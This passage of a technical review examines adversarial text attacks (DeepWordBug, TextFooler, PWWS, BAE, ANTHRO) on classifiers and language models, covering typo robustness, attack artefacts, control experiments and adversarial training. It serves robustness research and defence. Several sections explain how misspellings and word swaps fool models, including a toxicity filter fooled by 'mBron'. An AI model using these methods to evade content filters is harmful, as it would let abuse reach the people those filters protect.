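| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Each figure is an average over the six benchmarks, using the worst change in its group on each one. Picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the loss, so a typical typo lowers scores by less than the table shows. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about two points.

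The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos. An attack that searched for the most damaging misspellings in each question should lower accuracy at least as much as these random changes with the same number of edits.

Larger, more capable models still had the problem. GPT-5 lost about as much performance to word-level changes as Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, though GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking and might do better with more. Both commercial models have since had successors, so the figures reflect late 2025 rather than the current frontier. Direct runs of DeepWordBug or TextFooler against the leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce, so the results from random changes are the best available guide.

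A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of those changes in ranking would presumably also happen if the unaltered benchmark were run twice, since each test was run only once and several of the models are close in ability.

### What a misspelling does to word pieces

Like BERT, current models split a misspelt word into pieces. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally a single piece but becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types "asssembly". "Sembly" rarely occurs as a separate piece in training, so the model may handle it poorly.

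One such error per question has a small effect. Qwen 3 8B lost 1.78% and Qwen 3 32B lost 0.98%. *LiteToken* proposes removing rarely used leftover tokens from models' vocabularies, which cut the losses to 0.82% and 0.29%.

Changing many characters causes larger disturbances. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character replacements with random word deletions in 18 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At the same noise rate, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words.

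The comparison isn't quite even, because changing 10% of characters puts at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only that 10%. This difference could explain much of the gap, at least at its lower end.

Tao and colleagues also measured how far the noise in the same experiments shifted each model's probabilities for the next word, and this result matters more for choosing which model to attack. The 18 models reacted almost identically to missing words (a spread of 2.0% around the average curve) but less uniformly to changed characters (4.8%). The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models split words. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers (the programs that do the splitting), likewise reports that tokenizers that keep whole words together are more vulnerable to single-character errors than those that use small pieces.

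If TextAttack's DeepWordBug chose a misspelling because one model split it into tokens badly, another model may split it harmlessly. Tao and colleagues measured shifts in probability, not wrong answers, so it is still unknown how often the second model would answer correctly as a result.

### Does reasoning first help?

A model that writes out its reasoning may notice that "wondexful" means "wonderful". Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 by adding typos and extra spaces and deleting stop words, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Reasoning improved accuracy overall and corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but it did little for robustness. The changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

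That is an improvement of 0.41 points, or about 15% of the original drop (the paper gives 17%). Each condition was run only once, so the improvement could easily be noise. GPT-5, as a judge, also rated the written reasoning as worse when the question contained errors, so the errors can worsen the reasoning as well as the answer.

The test covers one model and leaves out the longer reasoning that newer models do by default. Because its changes are random, it also doesn't show whether reasoning helps against words that an attack chooses to cause errors. To find out, an evaluator should run the attack on the model in the mode people use, since errors found with reasoning off may disappear when it is on.

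### Leaked texts and worn-out sets

AdvGLUE's seed texts come from GLUE, which has been on the internet since 2018, and part of AdvGLUE is also public. In 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues worried that ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE. They avoided datasets from before 2022 in a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of text, but could not do the same when testing on altered texts.

Leakage can make the measured drop in accuracy too large or too small. Suppose a model would classify 85% of unseen reviews correctly and 75% of their altered versions, a drop of 10 points. If it has memorised the labels of only the original reviews, it might score 95% on those and still 75% on the altered versions, a drop of 20 points. If it has memorised the altered versions too, the drop may disappear. Memorising the originals probably also helps with the altered versions, because most of the words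 are the same.

The cleanest check for leakage is to collect new seed texts written after the model's training cutoff, attack the same model on them with the same tool and settings, and compare the drop in performance with the drop on the old set. A clear difference suggests that the old texts leaked into the training data, provided the new texts are about as hard.

Even without leakage, an old test set can stop distinguishing between good models. GPT-4 scored 92% on AdvGLUE's 422 question pairs in 2023. At that level, the margin of error on the difference between two models is around three to four points, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Scores were lower on the film reviews and entailment pairs, at about 70%, but qualified annotators matched the recorded label on only 80% of unaltered entailment pairs. A model that scores above 80% on those pairs may just be good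 at guessing which answer the annotators preferred.

Nobody seems to have published AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++ scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know whether these sets still separate them. Ordinary benchmarks offer a hint. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in right and wrong answers on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to rewording. They take this as a sign of saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well, so small changes in wording decide which ones score higher. On the other four benchmarks, question difficulty still explained most of the variation.

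To check whether an old test set is still useful for ranking current models, evaluators can split it in half at random, keeping versions of the same seed together, and rank the models on each half. If the two rankings disagree, the set is no longer good for ranking those models, even if it once worked for BERT and RoBERTa.

### Is attack evaluation getting harder?

In the workshop paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that generative models have made research on attacks less rigorous in three ways. The problems are harder to define because a general model has no single task at which it clearly fails. They are harder to solve because the space of possible inputs has no natural boundary. They are harder to evaluate because somebody has to judge free-form replies and closed models change without notice.

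Much of Rando and colleagues' argument depends on harmful output, which has no answer key. Classification and multiple-choice questions avoid the worst of this problem, since the right answer is known and a constraint can still limit how much an attack changes the text. They recommend well-defined smaller problems of this kind when the aim is scientific understanding. They also acknowledge the opposing view that the field looks messier because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones.

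Three of their points do apply to current language models. If a language model grades the replies, the altered text may fool the grader as well as the model under test. The idea of a test set that a model has never seen "no longer really exists" when the training data may span most of the internet. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so two runs a month apart may test different systems.

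Recording the exact model version and date helps, as Romanou and colleagues do for GPT-5 (the release of 7 August 2025), but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the test. Outsiders can no longer query the ChatGPT of 13 February 2023, so they can't check whether chance affected its answers on the 59 film reviews it got wrong. Including an open-weight model in the comparison gives later researchers at least one result they can reproduce.

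## Testing whether the errors reflect the attack or the model

Whatever model they attack, almost all the errors DeepWordBug adds to an error set involve misspellings, while none of TextFooler's do. These patterns are attack artefacts, meaning features of an error set that come from how the attack works rather than from where the model is weak. Most artefacts are less obvious than these two, and a tester can easily mistake them for findings about the model.

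### How an attack selects errors

Suppose a tester sorts the errors by the kind of change that caused them, such as a rare word or a wrong verb form. For each type *t*, let *a*ₜ be the number of changes of that type the attack proposes, *c*ₜ the share of those that pass its constraints, and *f*ₜ the share of the passing changes that make the model's answer wrong. Then

share of type *t* in the error set = *a*ₜ*c*ₜ*f*ₜ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*c*ₖ*f*ₖ

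Natural errors depend on different quantities. If *o*ₜ ordinary texts contain the difficulty and the model gets a share *e*ₜ of them wrong, then

share of type *t* among natural errors = *o*ₜ*e*ₜ / Σₖ *o*ₖ*e*ₖ

In the first formula, only *f*ₜ depends on the attacked model, and the tool sets the other two. Real attacks often change several words in one text and stop at the first success, but the same three filters apply.

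This invented example uses a sentiment classifier, 10,000 ordinary reviews and a word-replacement attack. For each difficulty, the classifier's error rate is the same in both settings, so the attack causes all the differences between the two columns of errors.

| Cause of the error | Error rate | Ordinary reviews with it | Natural errors | Changes proposed | Changes that pass | Errors in the set |
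|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 20% | 500 | 100 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Wrong word form | 10% | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Negation | 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 40% | 450 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rare words cause 17% of the natural errors and 80% of the errors in the set. Negation causes half of the natural errors, but the attack never adds or removes a "not", so the set has no errors of that type. If the tester adds a grammar checker that blocks 90% of the wrong word forms, their share of the set falls from 20% to about 2%, although the model hasn't changed.

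Reweighting can fix only part of this. The tester could weight each type by its natural share divided by its share of the set, which gives rare words a weight of 0.21 and wrong forms a weight of 0.17. These weights restore the correct ratio of five to one between them. Reweighting can't correct for negation, because its natural share is 50% but the set contains no negation items.

The gap can make a worse model look better. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors on rare words and wrong forms but twice as many on negation. It gets about half of the error set right, with or without the weights, so it looks like an improvement. But on the 10,000 ordinary reviews, its errors rise from 600 to 840, and generating more examples with the same attack wouldn't reveal this increase.

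### Grammar faults that people rarely make

Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool, on 3,115 adversarial examples from TextFooler and a genetic attack and on their seed texts. Several kinds of fault were at least ten times as common after the attack. (The paper mentions six kinds but lists seven.)

| Fault | Example | In seed texts | In altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
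| "-ing" verb without "are" or "were" | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | "can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun straight after a pronoun | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after a word like "can" | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

The total number of these faults rose from 67 to 1,054, about one for every three altered texts. By LanguageTool's count, 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's had more faults than their seed texts.

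The tools cause these errors. Their tables of similar words list "know" and "knew" as separate words with close meanings, and TextFooler's part-of-speech check accepts the swap because both are verbs. The true counts are probably higher, since Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

These counts don't show that the bad grammar fooled the model, because a replacement that introduced a grammatical error might have fooled it even if it had been grammatical.

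### Distant and rare words

Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks they studied tend to use replacements with low similarity to the original word. This is expected for TextFooler, because it usually takes the most damaging candidate, and a more distant word is probably more likely to do damage.

Many of the replacements are also rare. Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the classifier's training data. These are the medians:

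| | AG's News, original word | AG's News, replacement | Yelp, original word | Yelp, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

It would be easy to read this as evidence that BERT is weak on rare words and that the attacks discovered it. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran a baseline that points to a duller explanation. It picks words at random and replaces them with random WordNet synonyms. On IMDB, the original words were typically about 25 times as common as their replacements. For PWWS, which also uses WordNet, they were only about 7 times as common. (Both figures leave out replacements that never occur in the training data.)

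So PWWS's search made the gap smaller. The gap comes from the synonym list, because a common word has few synonyms as common as itself and many rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues didn't test TextFooler, which uses a different table, but it probably has the same gap. BERT-Attack is an exception to the preference for rarer words. BAE also gets its candidates from BERT, but its replacements are very rare, so the source of the words can't fully explain the difference. The two attacks have very different constraints.

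Hauser and colleagues also checked which label each word was most typical of, meaning the label where its relative frequency was highest. On AG's News, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced were most typical of the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements. They conclude that attacks often bring in words typical of other labels. For TextFooler the evidence is weak, because AG's News has four topics of equal size, so words unrelated to any topic would also score about 25%. The attack may mostly have removed evidence for the correct topic. PWWS's replacements do lean towards the wrong labels. Only 16% of them were most typical of the correct label on AG's News, and 34% on Yelp, where chance would give 50%.

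Rare words appear to be at most a small weakness of current models, at least when judging grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) gave seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often each model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower when the pairs were built from words that occur at most about once in six million than when they were built from common words.

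The losses came mainly where the answer depends on how a particular word is used. For example, people can be "lauded" but can't be "toiled". The models still handled agreement between words well, as in "this book" and "these books". Rare words alone therefore seem to do little harm to these models' grammar. Sentiment may be different, since it often depends on the particular word.

### Recognising the attack from its output

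Attack tools can leave artefacts distinctive enough to identify which tool was used. In *TCAB*, a BERT classifier given only the text correctly identified the attack in 46% to 78% of cases for attacks on RoBERTa, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% for guessing. The best classifiers also used information from inside the attacked model.

One negative film review in the collection praises a few moments and then calls the viewer "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". DeepWordBug changed "dissatisfied" to "dissatAsfied", TextFooler changed it to "incensed", and BAE changed it to "satisfied". TextFooler also changed "winds up" to "gusty up", a substitution based on the wrong sense of "wind". Few people type a capital letter in the middle of a word, and *TCAB*'s detectors use the number of words with mixed capitals as one of their features.

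If a program can recognise the attack this easily, a model's score on the set may depend on how it handles these marks. The controls below help a tester check for this.

### Changing random words at the same rate

Jin and colleagues repeated TextFooler's attack on BERT, but picked the words to replace at random and kept the share of changed words the same.

| BERT's accuracy | Movie reviews | AG's News | SNLI |
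|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Words chosen by TextFooler | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

Replacing randomly chosen words did between 16% and 35% as much damage as replacing the words TextFooler chose. If the damage had been equal, BERT would have a general problem with this kind of replacement. Instead, BERT handles most such replacements correctly, and most of the errors TextFooler causes depend on which words it replaces.

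This control is only half random, because the attack still queried BERT to pick the most damaging replacement for each word. Mozes and colleagues separated the two choices in tests on RoBERTa:

| RoBERTa's accuracy | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Random words, random synonyms | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| PWWS | 41.0% | 57.4% |

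On IMDB, replacing random words with damaging synonyms did as much harm as the full attack, while random synonyms lowered accuracy by only six points. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the two baselines could change up to 20% of the words and PWWS had no limit. Still, a tester who ran only Jin and colleagues' version would overestimate how much harm arbitrary synonyms do.

The random control has to change words at the same rate as the attack. *Searching for a Search Method* reports that an attack on BERT that took words in random order succeeded on 17.6% of movie reviews, against 17.0% with TextFooler's ranking. The random attack could keep going until it had tried every word, which may explain the apparent conflict with Jin and colleagues' results. Ranking mainly reduces the number of words changed, and a control with no cap on changes hides that. A random baseline can also be suspiciously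 weak, as DeepWordBug's was on AG's News, so it is worth checking how many words it changed.

### Changing the search, then the attack

Another control replaces only the search method and keeps the proposed changes and the constraints. If the mix of error types then shifts, the search accounted for part of the original mix. If the mix stays the same, it comes from either the model or the set of changes both searches had to choose from.

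The changes available to an attack can have a large effect on its results. *Searching for a Search Method* compares ten search methods on the same BERT model and 500 movie reviews, using three sources of replacement words, including HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units.

| Source of replacements | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 17.0% | 21.8% |
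| HowNet | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| WordNet | 53.4% | 65.8% |

With counter-fitted vectors, the choice of search changed the success rate by less than five points. The worst search with HowNet succeeded more than twice as often as the best search with counter-fitted vectors. The constraints also differed somewhat between the three word sources, so the words may not account for the whole gap, but the model was the same throughout, so the gap comes from the attacks.

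If two search methods find the same errors, that is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. The two attacks that Morris and colleagues studied search in different ways, but both produced bad grammar because they take replacement words from the same kind of word table.

Running a different attack on the same seed texts is a better test, especially if the two attacks have different artefacts. In *TCAB*, all twelve attacks fairly often succeeded on the same comment from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites. On IMDB, more than three attacks rarely succeeded on the same review. The low overlap on IMDB doesn't prove that those errors are artefacts, because each attack could make at most 500 queries per text, which is not many for a long review.

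It helps to compare where the attacks made their changes as well as whether they succeeded. *TCAB* prints eight successful attacks on the "nevertheless dissatisfied" review. Six changed "dissatisfied", and the other two changed "nevertheless". A typo and a bad synonym have little in common except their position, so these errors seem to reflect the model, an XLNet classifier. Its negative answer depended on one phrase at the end of a mostly friendly sentence. BAE's version doesn't count as evidence, since its replacement, "satisfied", reverses the opinion.

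If only one attack can fool the model on a seed text, the tester should look at what that attack does differently. The failure may still be real, but there is less evidence for it from outside the tool.

### Detecting, removing and repairing the artefact

A tester can train a detector to separate the altered texts from ordinary ones. If the detector does no better than guessing, the altered texts probably have no strong marks that it can detect. If it does well, as *TCAB*'s did, the texts are recognisably unusual, but the unusual feature may have nothing to do with the errors.

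The tester can then remove every item with a given artefact and score the models again. If their order and the gaps between them stay about the same, the artefact doesn't explain the differences between them. If one model's lead disappears, that model was probably better only at handling the artefact. If hardly any items remain, the set mostly tested how models handle that artefact.

Removing items changes the mix of those that remain. In the invented example, removing the items with rare words leaves 200, all with wrong word forms and still none with negation. Tightening a constraint can also replace one artefact with another, as when TFAdjusted's stricter thresholds favoured wrong verb forms.

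Repairing an item is more informative than deleting it. For example, TextFooler changed "biking" to "motorcycle" in one sentence, producing "A man with headphones is motorcycle". A tester can correct this to "is motorcycling" and ask the model again. If the model now answers correctly, the bad grammar caused the error; otherwise, the new word did.

Mozes and colleagues' detector similarly replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning, and flags the text if the model's confidence drops sharply. In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as negative. The detector restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa classified the text as positive again.

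On IMDB, these replacements raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 41.0% to 75.4%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 points. These results don't show conclusively that rare words caused the errors, because restoring the original word, as in the example, would fix almost any error. A better test would allow any common word except the original as a replacement.

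Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting the attacks to replacements as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but they had fewer candidates to choose from, so it's hard to say whether word frequency or the number of candidates mattered. A tester could settle this by rerunning the original attack after removing the same number of candidates at random.

Hauser and colleagues tested the broader question of whether odd wording in itself fools BERT. They made eight copies of each altered text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy (excluding stop words) with random neighbours from the word table, and added up BERT's scores. The copies must have read at least as strangely as the attacked texts, yet TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 10.3% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 6.1% on Yelp.

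So most of these errors depended on the particular words the search had found. Odd wording also did some harm, since the same treatment lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 94.6% to 87.9% on AG's News and from 97.3% to 94.5% on Yelp. The test probably understates that harm, because adding up eight sets of scores hides individual copies that BERT still misclassified.

When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with similar replacements, chosen without running an attack, TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4% on AG's News and 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. So a good part of the errors came from BERT never having seen text like this. The remaining errors, especially on AG's News, need another explanation.

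### When odd wording is still a weakness

If people read a strange sentence correctly and the model doesn't, the error should count as a weakness in the model, even if the attack made the sentence strange. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study usually gave TextFooler's reviews the right sentiment label, although many of the texts looked suspicious to them. Plenty of people also write "they does", particularly if English isn't their first language.

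Some errors occur on text that looks ordinary. Morris and colleagues' strict attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive. It's hard to blame this error on the attack, even though a program found the example. One such case is enough to show that the model can fail this way. The selection problem matters when someone counts such cases and concludes that the model usually fails this way.

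Odd wording may not matter at all to a deliberate adversary. In one insult from *TCAB*, DeepWordBug changed "moron" to "mBron" and the classifier no longer labeled it toxic, though the target would still understand it. When people checked *TCAB*'s altered texts, 81% of the abusive comments kept their label, compared with about half of the sentiment texts.

The artefacts can be what a defender needs to study. *TCAB* assumes that many attackers will use the most convenient public tool. If so, a filter will encounter the same mid-word capitals that fill the error set, and a detector trained on them will catch some of the attacks. But the set has no examples of changes the tool never proposed, which an attacker could make by writing a new tool or rephrasing the insult by hand.

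## Comparing attack-made errors with errors on ordinary text

Suppose an attack shows that a sentiment classifier fails when a key word is misspelt. This result predicts natural errors if the classifier also does worse on ordinary reviews with the same kind of misspelling. A direct study would test this across many models and kinds of change. Nobody seems to have published one for DeepWordBug or TextFooler, so the evidence comes from experiments that cover part of the question.

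### Collected typos and generated ones

In the oldest comparison, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) put misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing into French, German and Czech texts. They also generated typos, for example by replacing one letter in every word with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. They scored the English machine translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

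These are the German scores for a system that builds each word from its letters:

| System trained on | Unaltered text | Keyboard slips | Collected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Collected errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Both kinds of error | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.5 |

Training on either keyboard slips or the collected errors did not help with the other kind. The 34.6 probably overstates performance, because the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list. The top row can't show which kind of error is worse, since the slips affect every word and the collected errors only about 40% of them.

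When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors, they classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as missing letters. None of their generated typos left out a letter or misspelled a word the way it sounds.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues trained a translation system on text with random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, the same four edits DeepWordBug uses, and tested it on natural misspellings. The training recovered about half of the BLEU score lost to misspellings in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Deletions mattered most. When they were left out of training, the German score was 15.0 instead of 23.3, and training on substitutions alone didn't help.

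So errors made with DeepWordBug's edits can have something in common with real ones. But Karpukhin and colleagues placed their edits at random, and the large gains came on text with far more misspellings than people normally make. The training added 10.9 points when 39% of the German words were misspelt, but only 0.2 when 2.4% were. It also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, which differ from edited prose mainly in slang, new words and emoticons.

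### How people mistype

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator based on research on typing. Its rules, together with Belinkov and Bisk's sample, show where DeepWordBug's errors differ from those people make when typing.

| | People typing | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Which words | Longer words more often | Words that most affect the model's answer |
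| Which letter | Rarely the first | Any letter |
| Wrong letter | Usually from a neighbouring key | Random |
| Swapped letters | Often typed with different hands | Any two neighbours |
| Spelling by sound | Common in Belinkov and Bisk's German sample | Only by accident |

Readers found typos from Zhao and colleagues' generator more natural than the same kinds of edit made without regard to keyboard layout. Participants saw 15 English sentences from each source and, on average, judged 10 of the sentences with the generator's typos natural, compared with 4.8 of the others.

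Zhao and colleagues then tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on texts in four languages with one of three kinds of change: random edits, misspellings and other edits collected from Wikipedia, or typos from their generator. The table shows its accuracy.

| Task and typo rate | Random edits | Wikipedia edits | Simulated typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Maths, 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
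| Reading comprehension, 10% | 74.8% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| Reading comprehension, 40% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Entailment, 40% | 48.8% | 50.2% | 49.3% |

On maths tasks, random edits did six to ten points more harm than real errors. On reading and entailment tasks, the difference was within two points, so random edits would be a reasonable substitute for real errors there.

Zhao and colleagues write that the effect of their simulated typos generally falls between the other two. In their figures, this is true in only two of 15 comparisons, and in 12 the simulated typos did the least harm. One possible reason is that the generator never alters numbers, which matter a lot in maths. The Wikipedia list also includes some edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so it probably overstates the harm from real typos.

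The choice of wrong letter seems to matter little by itself. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. With the same number of edits, random letters lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and letters from neighbouring keys lowered it by 3.1. The kind of edit mattered far more. At a high edit rate (15.7% of characters), replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to how many of the original tokens remain after the edit.

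The number of errors also matters, but its effect is not proportional. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained a typo, then dropped. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one edit in each of 50%. A DeepWordBug example with one misspelling in 20 words is within the range where random typing errors had almost no effect. If it fools the model, the main cause must be the choice of word or misspelling.

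Hu and colleagues generated these typos instead of collecting them, so their study compares realistic rules with random ones but can't measure how often real users' typos cause a model to fail. Researchers can at least check typo rules against a record of real mistakes, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) did with 729,755 errors from Korean keyboard and voice input. Its five kinds of typo accounted for 96.2% of those errors. A generator that covers the right kinds can still produce them in the wrong proportions, but a corpus like this one also shows how common each kind is.

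The largest drops in accuracy in Hu and colleagues' study came from input that neither DeepWordBug nor TextFooler would produce. Rewording a question as casual speech lowered average accuracy by 7.4% in relative terms, compared with 3.0% for the average keyboard error. Rewriting speech into a compressed form, as some dictation tools do, lowered accuracy by 24.1%, or by 14.9% among questions that kept their meaning.

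Reasoning widened this gap in Qwen3 8B, the one model Hu and colleagues tested with and without it. With thinking mode on, the 7.3-point loss from random letters disappeared, while the loss from casual speech only shrank from 6.4 points to 5.5. The test had just 164 questions, and Romanou and colleagues found almost no such benefit when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned about misspelt questions. But if Hu and colleagues' result holds for larger models, a set of misspelling errors will be less and less useful for learning where those models fail.

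### When people replace the words

TextFooler's output could look odd because the program picks poor replacements, or because it is hard to fool a model by replacing single words. To separate these explanations, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave people the same task in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. 43 online workers tried to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel 170 IMDB reviews. They could only replace individual words, and had to preserve meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the classifier's new confidence, and colours marked the words that influenced it most.

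The researchers attacked the same reviews with four programs, including the genetic attack and SememePSO, which takes its replacement words from a database of basic units of meaning. Other people then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness.

| | People | TextFooler | Genetic | BAE | SememePSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that fooled the model | 48.8% | 99.4% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 100% |
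| Successes that kept their sentiment | 58% | 93% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| Queries per valid success | 10.9 | 515 | 3,558 | 293 | 140,956 |
| Loss of naturalness, on a 5-point scale | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Reviews with added grammar errors | 34.7% | 56.5% | 37.1% | 92.4% | 22.4% |

People did worse than TextFooler at both fooling the model and keeping the sentiment. They produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of the reviews they tried, while TextFooler did so for 92% (the product of the first two rows). In one review, a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and TextFooler changed it to "neatest". Both changes fooled the model, but raters still found both versions clearly negative.

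The successful human texts didn't differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program, but with only about 48 valid human examples, the test could have missed a moderate difference. BAE's 92.4% is hard to reconcile with its small loss of naturalness, so the grammar checker may have flagged something readers didn't mind.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues conclude that people are much more efficient, but their figure of 10.9 queries excludes the queries used to produce the coloured highlights. Producing the highlights takes about one query per word, or roughly 215 for an average IMDB review. Adding these once brings the human total to about 226, compared with 515 for TextFooler, whose figure includes its ranking step. The human advantage is therefore closer to twofold than fiftyfold, and it disappears if the interface recalculated the highlights after every change.

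The workers had done easier tasks first. They fooled the model 80% of the time when they wrote a review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they could replace words without having to keep the meaning. Their success rate fell to 49% only when they had to replace single words and keep the meaning. Much of the oddness in word-replacement errors therefore seems to come from the task itself, and having people do the task doesn't make the errors natural. The workers were also using the model to help them find failures, which ordinary reviewers don't do.

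### Spellings people really use

People also misspell words on purpose, for emphasis or to get past a filter. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 such spellings from more than 18 million texts, mostly from online discussions. They looked for words that sound alike but are spelled differently. Their attack, ANTHRO, uses only these spellings. Typical ones repeat letters ("diiirty"), split words with hyphens ("de-pres-sion") or change the capitals to make a point ("democRATs").

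They then had each attack misspell lists of offensive words and checked how many of the results occurred in real comments.

| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 0.27% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The DeepWordBug row covers only one version of the attack. Le and colleagues ran it through OpenAttack, which by default replaces letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. Few commenters type those characters, and converting them back to ordinary letters cut this version's success rate to between 1% and 6%. The version with random letters wasn't tested and would probably have scored higher.

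The measure is also strict, because a slip can be natural even if nobody has made it in that word before. ANTHRO has an advantage too, since its spellings come from similar comments. Even so, more than 90% of TextBugger's spellings never occurred in the news comments, although TextBugger imitates ordinary typos. Developers who want to know which spellings their filter will receive next month would do better to collect real ones than to generate them.

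### Does training on the errors fix ordinary mistakes?

If training a model on attack-made errors also reduces its mistakes on ordinary text, the two kinds of error have a common cause. If it only makes the model better at resisting the attack, we can learn little from those errors about ordinary use.

In Jin and colleagues' TextFooler paper, retraining BERT gave weak protection even against TextFooler itself. The retrained model still got only 18.7% of movie reviews right under attack, although the attack had to change 21.0% of the words, up from 16.7%. Jin and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and they don't report how the retrained model did on unaltered reviews.

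Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding either TextFooler's examples or TFAdjusted's much smaller, stricter set to the movie-review training data and averaging the results over five training runs. Neither addition significantly changed how well BERT resisted the attacks. On ordinary reviews, the TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy and the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it. The averaging makes this result more reliable than the earlier one, since differences between training runs can easily produce a gain of a few points. It also fits the idea that badly altered texts teach a model wrong labels.

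Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on random replacements, which made it much harder for TextFooler to fool but hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary texts. The weakness that this training reduced had therefore caused few of BERT's ordinary mistakes.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training a model against one attack also protects it against another. They trained a small version of BERT on ordinary text for one pass through the data, then on an attack's output for four more.

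| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews, DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
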